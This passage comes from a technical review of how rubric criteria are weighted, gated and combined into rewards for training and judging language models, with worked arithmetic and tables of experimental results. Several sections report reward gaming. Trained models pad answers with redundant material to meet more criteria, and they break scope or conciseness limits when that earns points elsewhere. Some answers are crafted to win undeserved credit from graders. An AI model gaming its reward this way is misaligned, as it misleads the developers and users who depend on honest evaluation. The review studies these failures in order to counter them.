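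The ten negative correlations may be mostly due to chance. If each rubric had about a dozen criteria and a true correlation of 0.195, roughly a quarter of the 48 correlations would be negative. Chance is less likely to explain the low average, which differs clearly from both zero and close agreement.

Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of the score an answer could keep if it failed one criterion that most of the panel called essential but met all the others. In the worst case for each rubric, the answer kept 95% on average. A rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria would give the same figure. In a long rubric, failing any one criterion lowers the score only slightly unless that criterion has a very large weight.

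These results are a reason to check expert weights, but not to replace them with equal ones. Aich and colleagues didn't test which weights agreed better with people's preferences between answers. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, official weights had no consistent advantage over equal ones, even when the official weights defined the correct ranking.

### Training on different weights

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with several kinds of reward. Implicit aggregation produced the best model overall on both HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In relative terms, that model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than a model trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. Explicit aggregation with hand-set weights also beat the untrained model, but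 Gunjal and colleagues found fixed sums brittle and hard to tune.

The reward with equal weights did worse than both. It also used the same generic criteria for every prompt, so this isn't a fair test of equal weights. Gunjal and colleagues blame the criteria, which missed what each prompt required. The lead of implicit aggregation can't be attributed to weights alone either, because the two judges also used different scales.

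A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 37.2% when trained with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Treating all the criteria as equally important therefore didn't lower the score, but leaving out the less important ones did.

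The 1.6-point advantage of unlabelled rubrics is too small to count as evidence against labels. Another run with rubrics from the same model, also written with access to reference answers, scored 35.9%, so differences of this size may be ordinary variation. A model trained without any rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%, so the effect of the labels looks minor by comparison.

Two later experiments found larger effects. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on real users' prompts, and Pan and colleagues trained two on chat and science prompts. The table compares equal weights with each team's own method. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores show how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length. GPQA-Diamond scores are the percentage of correct answers.

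| Method | Model | Test | Untrained | Equal weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Pairwise comparisons | Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Pairwise comparisons | Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |
| Certainty | Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | – | 61.9 | 76.5 |
| Certainty | Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | – | 55.1 | 65.7 |
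| Certainty | GLM-4-9B | Arena-Hard | – | 30.0 | 48.7 |
| Certainty | GLM-4-9B | GPQA-Diamond | – | 33.3 | 50.0 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models. Part of the gain may come from training towards the criteria GPT-4.1 weights most heavily, which people may weight differently.

Pan and colleagues' gains on GPQA-Diamond can't come from graders' shared preferences, because its questions have known answers. The gains are surprisingly large for a change in how rubric scores are combined, and some of the improvement probably comes from the majority marks their reward uses. Their baseline is equal-weight training, so the comparison doesn't show whether that training itself improved the models or made them worse.

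### Averages over many prompts and close pairs

One explanation for the mixed results is that weights make little difference when researchers compare whole systems over many prompts, but matter when two answers to one prompt are close. The arithmetic supports this, because the gap between two systems' average scores is the sum, over all criteria, of each weight times the gap in the systems' average marks. A system that is even slightly better on every criterion therefore scores higher with any positive weights.

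On a single prompt, one system can easily beat another on one criterion and lose on a different one. Suppose system A meets each of four criteria 70% of the time and system B 60% of the time, independently. If the weights add to 1, A leads by 0.10 on average whatever the weights are. But on 36% of prompts, each answer meets some criterion that the other misses, so the choice of weights could decide the winner. On 19% of prompts, these differences cancel out under equal weights and the two answers tie.

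Ties could account for much of the benefit of unequal weights. They make up 19% of comparisons and count as half correct, so breaking them correctly two thirds of the time would add about 3 points of accuracy without reversing any choice made by equal weights. That is close to Yang and colleagues' average gain of 2.6 points. Fan and colleagues' comparison also fits this explanation, because learned weights helped most with yes-or-no marks, which often tie.

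The consulting benchmark fits the explanation, but it was an easy case because o3 led on both halves of the score. *From Structure to Validity* seems to contradict the explanation, because its test found no gain even though it compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. This is likely because the test started from importance ratings of 1 to 5, which already break many ties and left later adjustments less to improve. Yang and colleagues' results on RubricBench, one of the two datasets behind that test, look similar. Assigned numbers, importance labels and lower weights for correlated criteria all scored between 77.8% and 78.2%, while equal weights scored 77.1%.

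If weights matter mainly for close pairs, the gains should also be larger on benchmarks where equal weights do badly. Pan and colleagues' results mostly follow this pattern, with an average gain of 2.2 points on RubricBench, where equal weights did best, and about 7 points on the two benchmarks where they did worst. Yang and colleagues' results do not follow it. Averaged over their five judges, the gain was 1.3 points on ResearchQA, where equal weights did worst (59%), and 2.8 points on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where they did best (79%).

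However, equal weights can fail either because two answers are nearly tied or because the criteria miss what people care about, so low accuracy is a poor measure of how close the answers are. The rubrics that a language model wrote for RubricBench probably failed because they missed what people care about, which would explain why certainty weights hardly helped.

Training should be especially sensitive to weights, because GRPO compares close answers to one prompt and magnifies small differences. Yang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since the new weights made the judge that supplied the training rewards, GPT-4.1-mini, only about one point more accurate, yet the trained models gained between 2.7 and 4.5 points on AlpacaEval. But Gunjal and colleagues' importance labels, which also change the ranking of close answers, brought no such benefit.

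A more direct test would need no new data. Researchers could group the pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores under equal weights, with ties as a separate group, and measure the gain from other weights in each group. If the explanation is right, nearly all the gain should come from ties and small gaps.

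## Rubrics and graders that do not reduce to a sum

Choosing better weights helps only if the right score is a weighted sum of the marks. In such a sum, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. That seems fair for tone and concision, but much less fair when a medical answer recommends the wrong dose and regains the points with a clear layout and advice to stay hydrated.

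Decision theorists call such a rule compensatory. Under a non-compensatory rule, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, a poor result on any critical criterion limits the total. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, argues that expert work needs this second kind of rule. A financial model with the wrong discount rate is worse than useless however well it reads, and so is a contract review that misses the liability clause. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion therefore scores zero. Any other answer scores

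0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that it meets. Each mandatory criterion is a gate, because failing it cancels the credit for everything else.

A gate works by multiplication. In *CARE* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum times the product of the scores on certain must-hold criteria. Each of these scores is 0 or 1, so a single zero makes the whole reward zero. *CARE* uses these criteria only to catch attempts to game the reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, a confirmed "pitfall" cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria.

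Other rules affect only part of the score. A rubric can make one criterion a prerequisite for some of the others, so that an answer with false facts loses its credit for citing evidence but keeps its credit for clear writing. A rubric can also group criteria and award a group's points only to answers that meet every criterion in it.

### A gate that looks like a sum

Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, E, and three minor ones, a, b and c. Each mark is 1 or 0, and the grader's score is

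score = E(1 + a + b + c)/4

An answer scores zero if it fails E. Otherwise it scores 0.25, plus 0.25 for each minor criterion it meets. Half of all answers meet each criterion, and meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting another.

Because the criteria are independent, each weight in the best linear rule is the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of answers that fail it. Answers that meet E average 0.625 and the others score zero, so E's weight is 0.625. Meeting a minor criterion adds 0.25 for the half of answers that meet E and nothing for the rest, so its weight is 0.125. A constant of −0.1875 then matches the overall average score of 0.3125:

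predicted score = −0.1875 + 0.625E + 0.125(a + b + c)

Each mark has a variance of 0.25, so the predictions have a variance of 0.25 × (0.625² + 3 × 0.125²), or 0.109. The scores have a variance of 0.121, so the best linear rule explains 90% of it.

An equal-weight rule does much worse. Its best fit uses the same constant and a weight of 0.25 on every criterion, and its predictions have a variance of 0.0625, which is 52% of the total.

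| Minor criteria met | Fails E: score | Fails E: best linear | Fails E: equal weights | Meets E: score | Meets E: best linear | Meets E: equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Both rules give credit to an answer that fails E and meets everything else, although its real score is zero. Equal weights give it the same score as an answer whose real score is 0.75. Among pairs in which only one answer meets E, equal weights rank the wrong answer higher 11% of the time and produce a tie 23% of the time.

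The best linear rule never makes that mistake, because E's weight is larger than the other three combined. But it does go wrong when all the answers to a prompt fail E. The real grader scores them all zero, which gives GRPO no training signal. A model trained on the linear rule would instead learn to earn points on the other three criteria with answers that still fail E.

A high R-squared therefore doesn't show that a grader adds up marks, as the ellipse task suggested. The fit even improves as essential failures become rarer. If 98% of answers meet E, the best linear rule explains 98% of the variance, but it is badly wrong on the few answers the gate exists to catch. It now predicts 0.37 for an answer that fails E and meets the other criteria.

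The grader in the original example would give identical scores a second time, so the unexplained 10% isn't noise. Adding the products Ea, Eb and Ec to the regression would raise its R-squared to 1.

### Gating on essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used gates to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics separate essential criteria from additional ones, and the reward is

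reward = content gate × format gate × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)

Each s is a mark between 0 and 1. The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly met, and 1 otherwise. The format gate is 0 if the answer gets stuck in a loop or mixes languages.

Yu and colleagues rescale the marks within each group of answers before applying the gate, which makes it less strict than it looks. If every answer falls short on an essential criterion but some come closer than others, the rescaling raises the best mark to 0.5, which is enough to pass. The model can then learn from questions where a strict gate would give every answer zero.

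Yu and colleagues compared this reward with the usual one for such questions, which checks only the final answer. The original model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. Training on each of three datasets raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the usual reward, and to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the rubric reward. The rubric reward also used more detailed criteria, rescaled marks and a specially trained grader, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gates contributed.

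### Criteria that depend on one another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested gates more directly. They point out that a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still produce a misleading total, because some marks should count only under certain conditions. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

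Their method, GEAR, begins with a map of which criteria depend on which, drawn up once for each rubric. The judge then gives each criterion a mark p between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the answer meets it. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted mark is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here q is the prerequisite's own adjusted mark, and λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each. The reward is the usual weighted sum, computed from the adjusted marks.

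Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.2 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for the evidence mark. The adjusted mark for evidence is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.32. If factual accuracy had also scored 0.9, the adjusted mark would have been 0.83.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO and changed only how they combined the marks. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks covering medicine, writing and law. The "hard gates" version uses the same map but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. In the "conditions in the wording" version, each criterion states its own prerequisites and the reward is a plain sum.

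| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Plain sum, conditions in the wording | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that, under a hard gate, one wrong mark on a prerequisite can discard valid credit elsewhere, while GEAR only reduces that credit. The particular dependencies matter too. When Lv and colleagues randomly rewired the dependencies, the Qwen model's score on the medical benchmark fell from 62.9 with GEAR to 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 from a plain sum.

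Rewriting the criteria gave about half of GEAR's improvement and kept the plain sum. This resembles the recoding of cues that makes Dawes's simple rules work. When a condition is built into a criterion's mark, adding the marks is less of a problem.

GEAR still removes a lot of credit that answers have earned. When an answer met a prerequisite, GEAR kept on average only 27% of the dependent criterion's mark, and hard gates kept 19%. On a smaller set of human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% and hard gates kept 23%. People checked 180 of the dependencies and judged 92% of them valid, but this doesn't show how many real dependencies the maps missed.

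### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests whether adding up marks caused its medical model to get worse by the physicians' criteria. Further runs kept the same criteria wording and training method and changed only how the marks were converted into a reward.

In one run, a language model had sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. The reward was

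reward = (W₁G₁ + … + WₖGₖ) / (W₁ + … + Wₖ)

where G is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise, and W is the group's total points. Another run used implicit aggregation, with one overall rating for the whole list. The paper's own method, ProRubric, uses the same groups but rewrites each one as a short description. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that would void the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

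| Reward | Detailed criteria | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

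Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The overall rating recovered slightly more. Shorter answers made almost no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

But every trained model in the table did far worse than the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. A likely reason is that ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can earn points. Answers from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

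The grouping also seems to matter more than the all-or-nothing rule. Partial credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and in the better rewards, no criterion earns points entirely by itself.

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help, which is good evidence against moderate reweighting. But the experiment didn't test weights large enough to guarantee that every answer that fails an essential criterion ranks below every answer that meets it. For a sum to do that, the essential criterion must outweigh all the others combined. In a rubric with 29 minor criteria worth one point each, it would need at least 30 points, and tripling gives it three.

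Models trained on the non-additive rewards also did better than those trained on a plain sum on the detailed criteria, even though the benchmark scores those criteria with a plain sum. The same was true of GEAR. On the official version of the same medical benchmark, models trained with GEAR averaged 61.5, while those trained on a plain sum averaged 55.2.

### Whether judges apply gates unprompted

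An overall rating might work well because the judge applies gates without being told to. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some evidence on this from edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
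| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Deleting the key advice barely lowered the overall rating, but this doesn't show that the judge has no gate, because the deletion also barely lowered the grouped reward, which has gates built in. Many of these answers had probably already failed the relevant group, so they had no credit left to lose. The result for needless tests is more informative, because the overall rating fell even though the criteria generally didn't forbid such tests. The judge was therefore doing more than adding up the criteria.

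School mathematics provides more direct evidence of missing gates. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four LLM judges marked 224 students' exam answers. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by two points or more on 64 of them. In 26 of those cases, the main problem was how the judge treated errors, often giving partial credit after a mistake where the expert gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Two human markers never differed by two points on a sample of 50 answers. However, the judges were told to give a cumulative score, which may have encouraged them to add up credit.

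Some judges count criteria even after being told not to. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, told judges which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The judges could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and the instructions banned majority voting. Six non-reasoning models applied the rule perfectly when the criteria did not conflict, but they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time in the 1,345 pairs with a conflict.

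Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. The models chose the same answer both times in 577 cases, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, as equal weights would predict. With reasoning switched on, three models broke this rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. The judges saw only the marks, so they couldn't have recognised an essential criterion. The results suggest that simple models resort to counting criteria, but they don't suggest that these models would ignore a dangerous dose.

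Human examiners don't always agree on what counts as a gate either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes Thai bar exam answers that examiners scored very differently. Of 26 LLM judges, only GPT-5.4 Nano agreed with the strict examiner on these answers, and its scores on other answers were noisy.

A judge also has to detect a failure before it can act on it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges who read a research agent's whole output at once can miss errors confined to one step or passage, but are better at catching problems that depend on the full context.

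A small experiment would show whether a particular judge treats an essential criterion as a gate. Researchers could write four versions of each answer, with the essential criterion met or failed and a minor merit present or absent. If the judge applies a gate, adding the minor merit should raise the rating only when the answer meets the essential criterion.

### The case for plain sums

A plain sum shows how many points each criterion added and why one answer beat another. A gate hides some of this, because an answer that scores zero may have failed one criterion or ten. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training on about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. All of them were required, but the reward was the fraction of criteria met.

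A sum also gives the model more to learn from than an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and answers meet each one 70% of the time, independently. Only 2.8% of answers meet all ten, so an all-or-nothing reward would give zero to every answer in about 63% of groups of 16. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a version of ProRubric that merged the whole rubric into one description had this problem, and about two thirds of its groups received identical rewards. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met has a different drawback, because two answers can earn the same reward by meeting quite different criteria. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls this ambiguity.

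Marking errors also affect a sum less than an all-or-nothing reward. Yu and colleagues' grader marked 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but answers had about three criteria each, and it got every mark right on only 87.3% of them. With ten criteria and independent errors, a flawless answer would have a 40% chance of losing an all-or-nothing reward. With an equal-weight sum, it would lose 5% of the reward on average.

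A grader can also open a gate wrongly, by giving credit for an essential criterion that the answer doesn't meet. When Yu and colleagues tested their grader on answers designed to win undeserved credit, it wrongly gave credit on 18.0% of the criteria. Mislabelling a criterion as essential would do even more harm, because it would affect every answer to that prompt. Aich and colleagues found weak agreement between a rubric's points and a simulated panel's view of what is essential, which suggests that such mislabelling could be common.

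*AdvancedIF* (2025) nevertheless found that an all-or-nothing reward worked best for teaching a model to follow instructions. The model scored 58.1 when trained on that reward, 53.6 when trained on the fraction of criteria met, and 55.7 when trained on an even mix of the two. One suggested reason is that using the fraction lets more marking errors into the reward, which seems to contradict the argument above.

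The two results can be reconciled. A wrong mark always changes a sum, but if an answer fails several criteria, a wrong mark rarely changes its all-or-nothing reward, which stays at zero. An all-or-nothing reward is therefore very noisy for the best answers and has almost no noise for bad ones. How the models were tested probably matters too. Benchmarks for following instructions typically require an answer to meet every criterion, while Lv and colleagues' medical benchmark, on which hard gates did worse than sums, gives partial credit.

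Plain sums may also suit tasks where more good material makes a better answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on a weighted sum lowered scores on general criteria, such as relevance and avoiding repetition, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric raised the writing score further, by 24.3, so even there a sum was not the best choice.

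Gates make most sense for failures that are both decisive and easy to check. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach for AI agents that use software tools. Ordinary programs check nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. The reward is a weighted average of scores on dimensions such as tool safety and helpfulness, and an agent that breaks a non-negotiable criterion gets a penalty score on that criterion's dimension. On four safety benchmarks, this reward lowered the average risk score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward.

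Their design also shows that the scoring for agents that pass a gate needs care. An agent that runs out of room before finishing gets −0.5, whatever it did. An agent that finishes but meets less than a quarter of the weighted criteria scores below −0.5, so it would have scored higher by not finishing.

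## What training does to the weights

An effective weight that a researcher measures at the start of training can be wrong by the end, even if nobody changes the rubric, the judge or the formula. The model writes new answers after every update, and each update favours whatever raised the score before. Dawes and Goldberg didn't have this problem because their formulas couldn't change the cues. The Illinois students had already taken their tests, and the patients' MMPI scores stayed the same whatever weights Goldberg gave them.

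### Easy criteria stop counting

Suppose a rubric has two independent criteria worth one point each, and half of all answers meet each one. Each criterion then accounts for 50% of the variance in the total score. If training raises the first criterion's pass rate to 98% and leaves the second unchanged, the first criterion's variance falls from 0.25 to 0.02 and its share falls from 50% to 7%. The shares change more if the second criterion starts out hard. If its pass rate rises from 10% to 50% while the first rises from 50% to 98%, its share of the variance rises from 26% to 93%.

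This change shows up only in standardised weights or shares of variance. The coefficients in a regression on the raw marks would stay the same, because each criterion still adds exactly one point.

Many criteria are close to this ceiling before training begins. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge score answers from 0 to 10 on each criterion and sorted the criteria by the untrained model's average. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, training on a fixed weighted sum raised the average on the easy criteria only from 9.37 to 9.51, but raised it on the hard ones from 3.24 to 5.24. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the model and dataset, received the same mark for all eight answers in a group.

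Every answer fails some of those criteria, and the model learns nothing from these either. *RuACT* (2026) examines such criteria with Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Among criteria that none of eight answers met, drawing 64 answers yielded one that met the criterion in only 21% of cases. Yet adding the criterion's text to the prompt raised the success rate from 1% to 91% on a sample of 100. The model could meet these criteria but almost never did so unprompted, so the points for them had no effect. A hard criterion gains influence only once some answers happen to meet it.

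Implicit judges, which give each answer one overall score, can also fail to separate the answers in a group. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge while training Qwen3-8B alternately to write answers and to write rubrics. All the answers got the same score in 32% of groups at step 200, 27% to 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The rubrics were also changing, so easier criteria are only one possible cause.

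### Trade-offs between criteria

Training can also change how criteria correlate. For two marks with the same variance,

r = (S − D) / (S + D)

where r is their correlation, S is the variance of their sum and D is the variance of their difference. Independent marks have equal S and D. An equal-weight reward favours answers with high totals and is indifferent to how they earn them. Training could therefore make the totals more alike while leaving the differences between the two marks as large as before. S would then shrink, D would not, and r would become negative.

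The table applies this to Dawes's rules X + 2Y and 2X + Y. The last column assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

| Variance of the totals | Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two rules | Pairs the rules order differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Half | −0.33 | 0.64 | 28% |
| A quarter | −0.60 | 0.38 | 37% |

If training works this way, a developer could safely use rough weights for the early steps, but the choice of weights would matter later. McClelland made a similar point about shortlists, where the remaining candidates have different strengths.

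Some criteria also conflict directly with conciseness, because adding material to meet them makes an answer longer. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and sorted the criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total reward kept rising while the style score stagnated. Scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily, because the model had learned to list redundant or irrelevant material that met more criteria. The groups whose scores rose had much more total weight than the others.

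A model can gain reward by breaking a limit if it earns more points on other criteria than it loses, even when the criteria have roughly equal weights. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes an experiment in which criteria about reasoning and criteria about staying within scope both had weights of about 2. Over training, success on the reasoning criteria rose by 91 percentage points and success on the scope criteria fell by 30, while answers grew from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters.

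These results show averages moving in opposite directions over time, but they don't show a negative correlation, which would mean that the more complete answers to a given prompt at a given step tend to be less concise. That correlation is what matters for GRPO, and any team that logs the marks for each criterion could calculate it at every step.

### When a fitted rule goes out of date

A rule that accurately predicted a judge's scores before training may fail afterwards, even if the judge hasn't changed. For example, if a judge weights completeness and accuracy equally, a rule that uses only completeness can predict its scores as long as the two marks are closely correlated. If the correlation between the marks falls from 0.9 to zero because the model learns to pad its answers with doubtful claims, the rule's correlation with the judge's scores drops from 0.97 to 0.71. If the correlation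 between the marks fell to −0.5, the rule's correlation with the scores would be 0.50.

Refitting the rule can also mislead when the judge uses a gate. In the earlier example of a gate with three minor criteria, the best linear weight on each minor criterion was 0.125 when half of all answers met the essential criterion. If training raises that share to 98%, the fitted weight nearly doubles, to 0.245. An analyst comparing the two fits might wrongly conclude that the judge now gives more weight to the minor criteria.

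No published study appears to have refitted a judge's linear weights at several points in training. Yazdani and colleagues come closest, with a network that predicts a criterion's difficulty and is updated on the latest marks after every step. The updates raised the correlation between its predictions and the next step's pass rates from 0.579 to 0.596. But the network predicts how hard the criteria are for the model, which reveals little about how a judge combines them.

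Researchers could run the missing experiment by saving answers from several stages of training, fitting a rule to one unchanged judge's overall scores at each stage, and testing each rule on the answers from every other stage. They could also have the judge rescore a fixed set of answers each time to detect any change in the judge itself. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests this kind of check on two real changes to a judge, a silent version update and a stricter prompt. The check would be essential in a design like DeepSeek-V4's, where the model in training is also the grader.

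### Weights that follow the model

If effective weights drift, a developer can adjust the stated ones during training. Huang and colleagues shift weight away from criteria that the best current answers already meet:

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − P + ε)²

P is the average score on the criterion as a share of the maximum, with the highest-reward answers in the group counted more heavily. ε is a small constant. The new weights are then rescaled to keep the same total. If two criteria start with equal weights and have P values of 0.95 and 0.50, the harder one ends up with about 100 times the weight of the other.

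The judge scores answers in pairs, and an answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins and whether each win is narrow or clear. Huang and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 general and 10,000 science prompts. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Gate | Fixed equal weights | Fixed weights from GPT-4o | Focal Reward, from equal | Focal Reward, from GPT-4o |
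|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 40.2 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 68.9 |

Fixed equal weights came within a point of GPT-4o's weights for every model, as Dawes would have expected. Focal Reward beat the better of the two by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Compared with a fixed sum, it raised the pass rate on hard criteria by 5 to 10 points and barely changed it on easy ones.

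On the four general benchmarks, Focal Reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average only when it kept updating the weights as the model changed. The average was 46.1 with fixed equal weights and 48.6 with Focal Reward. When Huang and colleagues calculated the new weights once and then kept them, the average was 46.0.

Rubric Response Theory, Yazdani and colleagues' method for inferring an answer's quality from its whole pattern of marks, depends less on updating its network during training. Each training step used eight answers to each of 32 prompts, with GPT-5.5 marking the criteria. The method's average gain over ordinary point scoring was 1.7 points. A frozen version of the network achieved 1.2 of those points, and updating it added the other 0.5. In medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the harder ones. But on two other models the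 average changes were −0.2 and +0.1 points, so the advantage may not be general.

The two methods treat a nearly universal criterion in opposite ways. Under Yazdani and colleagues' model, the best weight for telling apart answers of similar quality is

weight ∝ a × φ / (p(1 − p))

Here a is how sharply the criterion separates answers, p is the chance that an answer of that quality meets it, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point where a share p of its area lies to the left. For equal a, a criterion with p at 0.98 should get about 1.5 times the weight of one at 0.50, because a rare failure is strong evidence of a poor answer. Focal Reward would give a criterion with P at 0.98 less than a hundredth of the weight of one at 0.50, because the model has little left to learn from it.

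Focal Reward is worrying for safety criteria because, if nearly all answers avoid recommending a lethal dose, its formula removes most of the penalty for the few that recommend one. Under Rubric Response Theory, such failures still count heavily, but the method ignores the points the rubric assigns, so an equally rare failure, such as a missing heading, could count just as much.

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) evaluate with the weights people set and adapt only the training weights, favouring criteria that distinguish the model's current answers. Their method beat ordinary rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Evaluation with the original weights could reveal a neglected safety criterion, but only if the developer checks that criterion separately from the average.

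### Equal weights for groups of criteria

Xia and colleagues use a remedy much closer to Dawes's. They standardise the score for each group of criteria across the answers to a prompt, then average the groups with equal weights, so ten criteria about facts count no more than two about style. The table compares this with a plain weighted sum, averaging results from the last third of training, when the plain sum tends to do damage. The "random omission" column shows the better of two versions, one leaving out 30% of the criteria when calculating the reward and the other 50%.

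| Test | Untrained | Plain sum | Random omission | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The gains over the plain sum were smallest in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. Total rubric reward rose at almost the same rate under both formulas, so slower training doesn't explain the difference. Equal weighting helped because it applied to broad qualities. If every individual criterion had been given the same weight, the qualities with more criteria would still have dominated the reward.

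### Replacing criteria that no longer separate answers

Reweighting can't separate answers that tie on every remaining criterion. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces criteria on which all eight current answers get full marks. In one case, every script for a ghost story included the required elements, so the new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and got zero because the supernatural events still made no sense.

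Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and averaged the scores from four runs. Fixed rubrics gave 72.0. Replacing criteria raised the score to 74.0 when the new ones described desirable qualities and to 75.8 when they described flaws in the current answers. In 60 blind comparisons, people preferred the flaw-based version 38 times and the fixed one 13 times. The benefit was partly temporary, since of 846 new criteria that appeared unchanged in the next pass through the data, 24.5% again gave all eight scripts full marks.

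Changing the rubric during training makes rewards from different stages hard to compare, so a falling reward doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes a run in which the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 as the rubric became more demanding, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0.

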